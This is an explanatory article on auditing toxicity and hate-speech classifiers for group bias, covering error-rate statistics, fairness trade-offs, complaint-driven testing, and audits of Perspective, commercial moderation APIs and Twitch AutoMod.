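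Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found a similar problem in a toxicity classifier. Giving more weight to rare groups in training raised BPSN AUC for comments about white people from 0.780 to 0.884 and lowered the average score of the harmless ones. But the share of those scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The test set is small, so this is a rise from about one comment to about 20. Even so, a site that deletes everything above 0.9 could do more harm with the model that has the better BPSN AUC.

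A site can also derive a threshold from the cost it assigns to each mistake. If a score of 0.7 really means a 70% chance that a comment is toxic, the expected cost of mistakes is lowest at:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A site that considers hiding a harmless comment four times as bad as showing a toxic one should use a threshold of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. This works only if the scores can be read as probabilities. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that the raw scores of abuse classifiers agree poorly with people's judgements, so a site would first have to compare the scores with labels on its own comments.

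### Small groups and chance

The 67-point gap in the worked example depends on seven harmless comments. If the classifier had flagged two of them at random, both would have been about the subgroup in 3 of the 21 possible pairs. That probability, one in seven, is far too high to rule out chance.

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable with so few comments. The background had no false positives among four comments, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the rate were certainly 0%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula only when all the counts in a comparison are at least 30. For smaller groups it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and then adjusts for the observed counts. Applied to a single rate, this method gives a range of about 5% to 45% for the TikTok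 classifier that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 clips in unidentified languages.

Some groups are too small to test reliably. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 30% of a population gets an unfavourable result, at least 6 people in a group of 10 must get it before the difference is statistically significant. A rate of 50% in that group could reflect a serious bias, but the test could not confirm it.

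For AUC measures, a tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws comments at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the measure, repeats this 1,000 times or so, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Surana used this method and left out groups with fewer than 50 comments. When errors are rare, the bootstrap can give a range that is too narrow. If the test set contains no false positives, for example, every new set will also have none, and the range shrinks to a single point. A tester who leaves out a small group should report its result as unknown, because readers can mistake a missing row in a table for a clean result.

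Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 identity terms and five measures, a test produces 250 results, and about 12 of them would appear significant at the usual 95% level even if the model had no bias. A simple way to find out which surprising results are real is to repeat those tests on new comments.

### When one group's comments are toxic more often

In the Civil Comments data, 8% of all comments are toxic, but the figure for comments that mention gay people is 28%. Such a difference makes it impossible to equalise everything that a tester might want to equalise. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation between the error rates, the share of toxic comments (*p*) and precision, which is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic:

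FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments in both sets, and that 80% of its flags are right in both. For every 1,000 comments:

| | All comments | Comments that mention gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 284 |
| Toxic and flagged (80% of these) | 64 | 227 |
| Harmless and flagged (a fifth of all flags) | 16 | 57 |
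| Harmless | 920 | 716 |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 7.9% |

The false positive rate is more than four times as high for comments that mention gay people, although flags are equally reliable in both sets. To lower that rate to 1.7% while still catching 80% of the toxic comments, the site would need a classifier that better separates toxic from non-toxic comments that mention gay people. About 95% of its flags on those comments would then be right, compared with 80% overall, so flags would no longer be equally reliable.

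Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The program's maker replied that its precision was about equal for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision, the false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal across the two groups.

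Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider a score calibrated within a group if, for example, 70% of the group's comments that score 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score. They also want harmless comments to have the same average score in each group, and toxic comments too. Call these averages *x* for harmless comments and *y* for toxic ones. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its share of toxic comments:

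(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, and therefore *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

If toxic comments have an average score of 0.7 in both sets, harmless comments must average 0.03 in the set where 8% of comments are toxic and 0.12 in the set where 28% are. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups have equal shares of toxic comments or the model makes no mistakes, giving every toxic comment 1 and every harmless comment 0.

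How much this matters in practice depends on how much the groups' shares differ. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria once the researchers allowed small gaps. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which very small gaps are possible only when the shares are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Shares of 8% and 28% therefore leave less room than shares of 8% and 10%.

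These results do not explain every gap. In the worked example, half of each group's comments are toxic, so equal error rates are mathematically possible and the 67-point gap needs another explanation. A developer who attributes a gap to different rates of toxicity should put the actual numbers into Chouldechova's formula and show that they account for it. The 28% is itself based on raters' labels. If raters wrongly label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a model can be perfectly calibrated to those labels and still repeat the raters' mistake.

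Calibration needs to be tested separately for each group. Surana compared scores with the actual share of toxic comments and found an average error of 0.013 overall, but between 0.039 and 0.144 for comments mentioning particular identities. Some of this difference comes from group size, because the measure counts every deviation as an error, and chance deviations tend to be larger in a group of 83 comments than in a background of 18,217.

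### Choosing a measure by use

Since a site cannot equalise everything, it has to decide which mistake matters most for what it does with the scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument for other fields. Where a test only triggers a second look, false negatives may matter most. Where a decision puts someone in jail, false positives do, and a doctor who reads a score needs it to be calibrated. Similar reasoning applies to moderation:

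| What the site does with the score | What to compare between groups first |
|---|---|
| Deletes or hides comments above a threshold | False positive rate at that threshold |
| Warns writers before they post | False positive rate at the warning threshold |
| Sends flagged comments to moderators and publishes the rest | False negative rate, because nobody reviews the abuse that the classifier misses |
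| Ranks comments for readers | BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and both average equality gaps |
| Shows moderators the score as a probability | Calibration within each group |

Testers also need to check the false negative rate, because a site could equalise false positive rates at zero by flagging nothing, which would leave every group exposed to abuse. Moderators' workload matters too, because a harmless comment that waits two days for review may appear too late for the discussion.

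*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real differences between them. Suppose that abuse of one group consists mostly of crude slurs, while abuse of another consists mostly of hints. A good classifier will probably miss more of the hints, even if it has no stereotype about either group. If a classifier has equal false negative rates for the two groups, it could therefore be unusually bad at recognising the slurs. A tester can check by comparing the groups' error rates on crude abuse alone, then on hints alone, if there are enough examples of each.

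## Turning user complaints and appeals into evidence

Group-by-group tests cover only the groups and phrases that testers have thought of. A user complaint can add a case they missed, because it usually starts with something a real person wrote that a model or moderator misjudged. But one complaint is evidence of only one bad decision, and someone still has to find out whether the group's name caused it and how many other people are affected.

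### Where complaints go

People who can see a score can complain to the company that made the model. Google's technical description of Perspective includes a function, SuggestCommentScore, for submitting corrections. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* credits Google with setting up a feedback process, and says the New York Times tested how Perspective scored different groups and told its moderators the results. Ordinary commenters seldom saw a score, so this channel mainly suited publishers and developers. It will close along with Perspective.

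Most users learn only that their post has disappeared, and their first option is to appeal to the platform. According to the European Commission, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users clearly and specifically why they removed a post or restricted an account. But a reason such as "hate speech" doesn't include the classifier's score or threshold.

The appeal form also limits what an investigator can learn. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not say why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times (*EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). On 30 November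 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to change this legally binding. Within four months, Meta must add a text box to its appeals, where users can explain, for example, that they were using a reclaimed slur, and let them attach up to three files.

A European user who loses an appeal can go to an outside dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays the costs whichever side wins, but it does not have to follow the decision.

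The remaining option is to complain in public, as people did about Perspective in 2017. *Welcome to TikTok's endless cycle of censorship and mistakes* (Ohlheiser, 2021) observes that users often find it most effective to post about a platform's mistake there and hope the post goes viral. This favours people who already have an audience.

An investigator should keep appeals separate from reports about other people's posts. Appeals against removals mostly point to possible false positives, while reports of abuse that a platform left up point to possible false negatives. A single total of "complaints about gay content" would combine complaints from gay people whose posts were removed, gay people who reported abuse, and people who reported posts because gay people wrote them.

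### From one complaint to a repeatable test

The first job is to write down what happened before anything changes. For the sentence that Jessamyn West typed into Perspective's public text box in August 2017, the record would look like this:

| What to record | The 2017 complaint |
|---|---|
| Exact text | "I am a gay black woman" |
| Score | 0.87 |
| Date | August 2017 |
| Model version | Unknown |
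| Threshold | None in the text box; 0.9 for Wired's map of trolling |
| Action taken | None, because West was testing the tool |

The record should include the site's threshold. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most sites using Perspective set it between 0.7 and 0.9, so some would have flagged West's sentence and others would not.

The version matters because a vendor can replace a model without telling anybody. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. If the vendor gives no version number, the date is the best substitute.

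Next, the investigator submits the identical text to the same system, matching capital letters, punctuation and length. Length matters because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation omitted. If the score is the same but the site acts differently, the site may have changed its threshold, used a separate list of banned words or had a human moderator decide. Perspective now uses a much later model than it did in 2017, so a low score for West's sentence today would not show that West was wrong then.

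Reproducing a reported error requires testing the system that made it. In 2017 Engadget reported that Facebook had removed a post about racism by the psychologist Mary Canty Merrill, along with several older posts that began "Dear white people", and had suspended her profile for a week. The article's writer put "Dear white people" into Perspective and got a score of 61%. That score is evidence of how Perspective rates the phrase, but it can't explain Facebook's decision.

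Once the result is reproducible, the investigator changes one identity term at a time. West's best-known comparison, with "I am a man" at 20%, changes the gender, adds two identity terms and makes the sentence longer. These sentences separate the possible causes:

| Sentence to score | What a much lower score than 0.87 would suggest |
|---|---|
| I am a straight black woman | "Gay" raises the score |
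| I am a gay white woman | "Black" raises the score |
| I am a gay black man | "Woman" raises the score |
| I am a tall young woman | "Gay" and "black" raise the score, separately or together |

The last sentence is needed because the first three could all score about 0.85 even if the model were biased. If either "gay" or "black" is enough to produce a high score, removing only one changes little. If "I am a tall young woman" also scored 0.85, the cause would more likely be "woman" or the frame "I am a...".

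Testing other frames shows whether the problem extends beyond one sentence. The investigator might try "My sister is a gay black woman" and "As a gay black woman, I enjoyed this article", each paired with a "tall young woman" version. Suppose the version with the identity terms scores higher in all ten frames. If each version were equally likely to score higher, and the frames were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The evidence is weaker than that because frames are never fully independent, so the ten should differ as much as possible.

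None of this shows how often the error happens on a real site. Suppose a site receives 10 million comments a month and, as on Wikipedia's talk pages, about 0.21% of them are harmless and contain "gay". That is about 21,000 comments. The investigator draws a random sample of comments containing the word, without looking at scores or complaints, and has people label them until they have found 683 harmless ones. If the classifier flagged 137 of those, the false positive rate is about 20%, give or take 3 percentage points, and the site wrongly flags between about 3,600 and 4,800 such comments a month. At a made-up background false positive rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag about 420.

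The comment that prompted the complaint has to stay out of this sample unless it comes up by chance, because the classifier had already flagged it.

Finally, the sentence and its variations go into a permanent set of tests, which the developer runs before releasing each new model version and the site runs before changing its threshold. Each test needs a stated condition for passing, such as that the sentence scores below the threshold and no more than, say, 0.05 above the "tall young woman" version. The threshold alone is too weak a condition, because West's sentence would have passed at a threshold of 0.9. The set should also include an abusive counterpart, such as "I hate gay black women", which must still score high.

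### TikTok's filter, Arabic slurs and Instagram's bans

In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a TikTok creator with more than 340,000 followers, tried to edit his biography on Creator Marketplace, a service that connects creators with sponsors. The service rejected phrases including "Black people", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate, but accepted "pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy" (Smith, 2021, *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat*).

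Viewers asked Tyler to test other ethnicities. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) reports that "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter" all passed, while "supporting Black equality" did not. Tyler had changed only the identity term, which made it hard to argue that the filter blocked slogans in general.

TikTok apologised and said, in a statement quoted by The Daily Dot, that a filter for phrases associated with hate speech had been "erroneously set to flag phrases without respect to word order". So the fault lay in a list of phrases, not in a stereotype that a classifier had learned from data. Such a filter can reject a biography that contains all the words of a banned phrase, even if they are far apart. "Black" might therefore have completed a banned phrase with a harmless word elsewhere in Tyler's text. Typing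 "Black" into an empty biography and then restoring the rest word by word would have tested this explanation, but it would have required a record of the whole biography.

TikTok also announced that it had fixed the error, but Tyler told Forbes after the statement that the phrases were still being flagged, according to Capital XTRA's *TikTok algorithm controversy*. The two accounts may describe different hours of the same day, or the first repair may have been incomplete. Retesting a dated list of the rejected phrases after each announcement would have shown which explanation was right.

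The second case began in November 2021, when an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. The account wrote in the caption that the post was meant "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta's moderators reviewed the post five times, according to *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) by the Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on appeals against Meta's decisions.

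| What prompted the review | Result |
|---|---|
| A report for nudity or sexual activity | Post stayed up |
| A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| The account's appeal | Restored |
| A report for hate speech | Removed again |
| The account's second appeal | Stayed removed |

Three of the five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, made the wrong decision. Meta's rules allow people to use slurs about themselves or quote slurs to condemn them, and the caption stated the purpose. Human moderators, like classifiers, can react to a word and miss its meaning. Investigators could learn little more because Meta's moderators do not record their reasons.

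Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Oversight Board noted that this route favours posts in English and posts by groups that are well represented among Meta's staff. After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed one of the words and removed it from its Arabic slur list, but kept it on the Maghreb list. The Board did not know whether the case had prompted that review. It also found that Meta measured the overall accuracy of its hate speech enforcement but did not separately measure how well it recognised reclaimed slurs. Without that measurement, Meta could learn of an error from an appeal but could not tell how common such errors were.

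In 2019, according to VentureBeat, engineers at Instagram's parent company themselves discovered that a moderation algorithm on Instagram was 50% more likely to ban Black users than white users. The account is second-hand and brief, and it omits how the engineers identified users' race and whether the two groups had broken the rules equally often. If it is right, though, individual complaints could hardly reveal this kind of bias. If a platform bans 2% of white users and 3% of Black users in a year, each banned user sees only their own ban, and detecting the difference requires records of both groups.

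### When users test together

Tyler's viewers suggested further tests. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of collaboration in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collecting 15 cases in which people found harmful behaviour in a system while using it. They divide the process into four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear of it, users propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the system.

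In 2020, Twitter users gathered evidence about racial bias in the site's image cropping. One user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the user, who was white. Others tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against a pattern. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people were using it in ways its team had not expected.

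None of the 15 cases involves a toxicity classifier. In the closest case, a group of YouTube creators compared which videos had lost their advertising and concluded that the system penalised LGBTQ+ content. The collection also cannot show how often user testing works, because Shen and colleagues found their cases by searching the news and social media, where complaints that nobody noticed would not appear. Some of the "everyday users" were also specialists. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was doing an ordinary search when she found an advertisement linking her name to an arrest record, and she then ran a formal study.

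Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tried the method on Perspective with 17 people who had no technical background. Auditing a whole system normally requires thousands of labels, which volunteers are unlikely to want to supply, so they built a tool called IndieLabel. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), a participant rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", including extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic. The tool then estimates how that person would rate a much larger set.

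The tool estimates the participant's missing ratings from patterns in the individual raters' scores in Perspective's training data, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. The participant then chooses a topic, sees where Perspective's scores differ most from the estimates, and picks examples for a report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Working separately, the participants found problems that experts had already documented. They also raised some that had received less attention, including veiled hate that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged. HateCheck had tested reclaimed slurs nearly two years earlier, but the participants raised the subject from their own experience. They sometimes disagreed, as they did about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a comment used it as an insult,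 and others wanted it flagged everywhere. A developer has to choose between these views, because collecting more data won't resolve the disagreement.

The tool's estimated ratings are less reliable when few of the original raters resembled the participant. This is most likely for people from small groups, whose complaints matter most here, so participants should read and label the examples themselves before reporting them. The study could identify problems but not measure how common they are, because it had only 17 participants and they chose their own topics.

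### What the appeal figures count

In February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since the DSA gave them the right, and that platforms had reversed 30%. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and found a higher reversal rate. Outside dispute bodies see far fewer cases. The best documented is Appeals Centre Europe, which has a review team in Dublin and published its latest results in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

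| Source and period | Appeals or disputes | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, up to February 2026 | 165 million appeals to platforms | 30% |
| Maynard, July to December 2025 | 45.3 million complaints decided by platforms | 39.1%, including partial reversals |
| European Commission, January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes reviewed by outside bodies | 52% of closed cases |
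| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 disputes received | 74% of cases in which it could review the content |

These figures probably overstate how often removals are mistaken, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. The 74% covers only disputes in which the Appeals Centre could see the post. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that were no longer public and received two. A ruling that overturns a platform's decision may also change nothing for the user. Platforms can ignore these rulings, and little information exists on how often they do.

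The figures also do not measure bias against a group. They combine hate speech with scams, counterfeit goods and much else, and fraud was Appeals Centre Europe's largest category of eligible disputes from April to September 2026. None of the totals in the table separates posts by or about gay people, Muslims or any other group. Davies (2026) reports that complaints about hate speech came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy, but this breakdown is by country, not by the group the posts targeted. An earlier Appeals Centre Europe report, covering April 2025 to March 2026, named groups that hateful posts had targeted, among them Roma people, migrants and LGBTQI+ communities. These cases are evidence of under-moderation, but they cannot show which group it affects most without the number of harmless and abusive posts about each group.

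Platforms could publish a useful breakdown of appeals without asking users their race or sexuality. They hold the text of every post under appeal, so they could search it for identity terms and report, for each term, how many posts they removed, how many writers appealed and how many appeals succeeded. A high success rate for appeals over posts containing "lesbian" would be a good reason to test the classifier on that word.

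### Equal complaints, unequal errors

Even that breakdown could mislead, because groups may differ in how readily they appeal. In this made-up example, two groups each post 50,000 harmless comments:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 20% |
| Share of wrong flags appealed | 5% | 1% |
| Complaints | 100 | 100 |

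The classifier is five times as likely to flag a harmless comment by somebody in group B, but a manager who counts complaints would see no difference between the groups. Dividing each group's complaints by the share of wrong flags that people appeal would give the true number of wrong flags. The site doesn't know that share, because it knows how many flags people appealed but not how many of the others were wrong.

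Appeal rates can differ for many reasons. Writers may not notice that a site has ranked their comment lower. A form in a second language takes more effort. People whose posts have been removed several times may stop appealing, so complaints could fall as the bias gets worse. Someone who has not come out as gay may not want to explain a post to a stranger.

Reports about other people's posts have similar problems. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), based on interviews with 25 people who had recently flagged social media content, describes flagging as voluntary work that takes several steps, makes users fit their concern into the platform's categories, and raises privacy worries. People also differ in what they would report. Kumar and colleagues found, for example, that young adults were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A rise in reports may therefore mean that abuse has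 increased or that different people are reading the posts.

The remedy is to check decisions that nobody complained about. Suppose the classifier flagged 10,000 comments from group A in total and 20,000 from group B. The site draws 400 flagged comments at random from each group, whether or not the writers appealed, and gives them to reviewers who cannot see the score or the original decision. With the numbers above, the reviewers should find about 80 harmless comments in group A's sample and about 200 in group B's. Complaints still help the site decide which groups and words to sample first.

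Coordinated reports can distort the evidence further. The people who ran the Instagram account about queer Arab culture told the Oversight Board that homophobic trolls often mass-reported its posts. Investigators can limit this distortion by counting reported posts instead of reports, so that 500 reports of one post count as one case, and by checking whether the same accounts keep reporting the same people.

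A site should be even more careful about using reports or the resulting decisions as training data. Three of the five moderators who saw the Arabic post judged it hate speech, so a classifier trained on their majority verdict would learn to remove similar posts.

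## Testing a deployed system from outside

Only the company that runs a classifier can draw a random sample of the comments it flagged. Everyone else can usually only send the system text and see what comes back. Researchers call this a black-box audit, because the model's weights and training data stay hidden. Jessamyn West's test of sentences in 2017 was a very small audit. A larger one can estimate error rates and compare them between groups.

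### How to query a closed system

The auditor first needs labeled texts about each group, both harmless and abusive. These usually come from public research datasets or test sets such as HateCheck. Using several is safer because the vendor may have trained its model on one of them.

A program then sends the texts and saves each response with its date and any version number. Rate limits can make this slow. In 2024 Perspective accepted one query a second, so a million texts would have taken almost 12 days. Sending some texts again in a different order shows whether the responses are stable.

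An auditor testing a platform's system also has to keep abusive test messages away from real users. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) searched 43 large platforms for one with private spaces and a configurable machine-learning moderation tool, and found only two candidates, Reddit and Twitch.

The auditor should choose the threshold before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to pick the one that shows the largest gap between groups. The auditor then uses the labelled texts to calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group. To find the cause of a gap, the auditor changes one feature of a text at a time and compares the scores.

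### Changing the words that name a group

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, scored 198 phrases in English, French and German with Perspective. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "As a French man" scored 3%. The two sentences differ in gender as well as group, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from "Black". Across the wider set, which is better evidence, texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to get a high score than equivalent texts with other descriptions.

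Scores also varied widely by language. A comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch thought different training data probably explained this. Another possible reason is that Perspective scored German text higher in general, as *Toxic Bias* (2023) concludes. But AlgorithmWatch also found that the differences between descriptions were largest in German, which a general shift would not produce. Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions.

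A word's effect also depends on the words around it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists Perspective scores from August 2017 in which "I am a man" scored 0.20 and "I am a white man" 0.66. "I am a white woman" scored 0.77, and adding "gay" raised that by at most 0.03. An auditor who had tested "gay" only in that sentence would have concluded that the word had little effect. According to the same paper, Perspective had improved considerably by 2020.

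The largest test of this kind, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), covered five commercial services: Perspective and the moderation tools of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It matched 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and compared scores within 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from real posts.

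Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service. The gap averaged 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+", so a test that used only the newer, more formal term would have missed most of the problem. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than the matching terms for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased on this test.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

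Testers can measure how a word changes a score by writing their own sentences, but they need real posts to see how a classifier treats what people write. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

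The researchers also read the tweets. Earlier work in linguistics had described "mock impoliteness", playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. Perspective did not recognise these exchanges as friendly and gave high toxicity scores to words with a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

The comparison between accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets of people wrote about different things and may have sworn at different rates, and an account's average score is not a false positive rate. Perspective also measures rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue for racial segregation politely, so low scores for such tweets may be correct by Jigsaw's definition, although a site that relies on them will leave a lot of racism up. It took reading individual tweets to show that the drag queens' scores were wrong. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024)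 describes a later study by Dorn and Kezar with a similar result, in which language models labelled queer writers' reclaimed slurs as harmful.

### Error rates of five commercial services

Hartmann's team sent about five million queries. To measure error rates, they used four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The main contrast is between Civil Comments, which consists of longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, and ToxiGen, which contains statements written by a language model. ToxiGen's hateful statements are mostly implicit, meaning they express contempt or a stereotype without slurs or swearing.

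| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% false negative rate reported for OpenAI's service is probably a mistake. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is one minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. That would be 80.6% here, but the paper gives 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are right, the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

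The services miss hateful content in both human-written and machine-written text. On a set of real social media posts that imply stereotypes, Perspective missed 55% of the hateful ones, OpenAI's service 53.4% and Amazon's 25.1%.

Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, in line with the figures Jigsaw reports, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. The Civil Comments result may not be typical, because Jigsaw published that dataset itself.

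The worst result for a single group came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of those texts were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless. The service's pinned AUC was 0.49 for this group, no better than guessing, and 0.41 for disabled people. The usual objection to pinned AUC does not apply here, because half of each group's texts were hateful. OpenAI's service scored 0.86 for Jewish people and 0.93 for disabled people.

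Google's figures may have a simpler cause than a stereotype. Its service returns 16 scores, and several, including "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance", name a subject instead of a kind of abuse. The paper includes these in its list of hate speech categories. According to the paper, the team used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset. If those categories included the subject ones, harmless texts about Jewish or disabled people would easily have scored above the threshold.

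This would explain two otherwise odd results: "tax" was one of the words that contributed most to Google's false positives on one dataset, and replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, as one would expect if both words just indicated religion. But Hartmann's team reports that the false positive rate stayed high in several configurations. Either way, a site that treats all 16 scores as signs of abuse will hide a lot of harmless discussion.

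### Twitch's AutoMod

Shukla's team audited AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, on the platform itself. Streamers can turn on AutoMod to filter their live chat and can set its strictness separately for several kinds of hate speech. The researchers opened streams that nobody else would see. One program posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. The team drew over 107,000 comments from four datasets and ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025.

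At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. The results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| Real posts that all raters found offensive, and other posts | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |

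On the first set, AutoMod blocked the same share of hateful and harmless messages, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. On the last set, raising the strictness setting from the lowest active level to the highest only increased the share of hateful messages it caught from 5.3% to 6.4%.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when somebody clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model write affirming, educational or neutral sentences around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5% at the strictest.

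The researchers selected these phrases for their sensitivity from a dataset built to study offensive posts and stereotypes, and at least one contained the word "bitches", so the percentages do not mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten affirming messages on Twitch. The much lower rates for harmless messages in the table are a better guide to ordinary chat. But the test does show that AutoMod fails to apply an exception in Twitch's own rules.

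To isolate the effect of slurs, the researchers also took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. A slur makes a post more hateful, so some increase in blocking is reasonable, but these posts were already offensive without one.

Disguising a word can make a classifier less likely to flag it. Shukla and colleagues started with 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod always blocked in their normal spelling. It blocked 42% when they changed the spelling but kept the sound, 22% when they inserted spaces, and 4% when they replaced some letters with asterisks. Perspective had the same weakness in 2020. AlgorithmWatch found that "Your comment is stupid and wrong" scored 93%, but 24% when a lookalike character replaced the "d" in "stupid".

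### How keywords cause both kinds of error

A service can block too much harmless speech about a group and still let through most of the hatred directed at it. AutoMod blocked nearly all of the affirming test sentences, but its filter for sexuality and gender caught only 17.5% of the hateful messages in that category. Hartmann's team found that all five services tended to flag harmless texts about LGBTQ people and miss implicit hate against them.

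A classifier that relies on keywords can wrongly flag harmless messages about a group and also miss hateful ones. Suppose a site receives 100 hateful and 100 harmless messages about gay people, and its classifier flags every message containing "gay" or a slur. If 60 of the hateful messages and 30 of the harmless ones contain such a word, the classifier misses 40% of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold until "gay" is no longer enough for a flag would let more harmless messages through, but the classifier would also miss every hateful message whose only keyword was "gay". Lowering the threshold would not help the classifier catch hateful messages that contain no keyword.

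The audits suggest that real systems work somewhat like this. A language model checked the hateful messages that AutoMod missed and found no swear words in about 90% of them. In the set designed to fool classifiers, 73% of the harmless messages that AutoMod blocked contained swearing.

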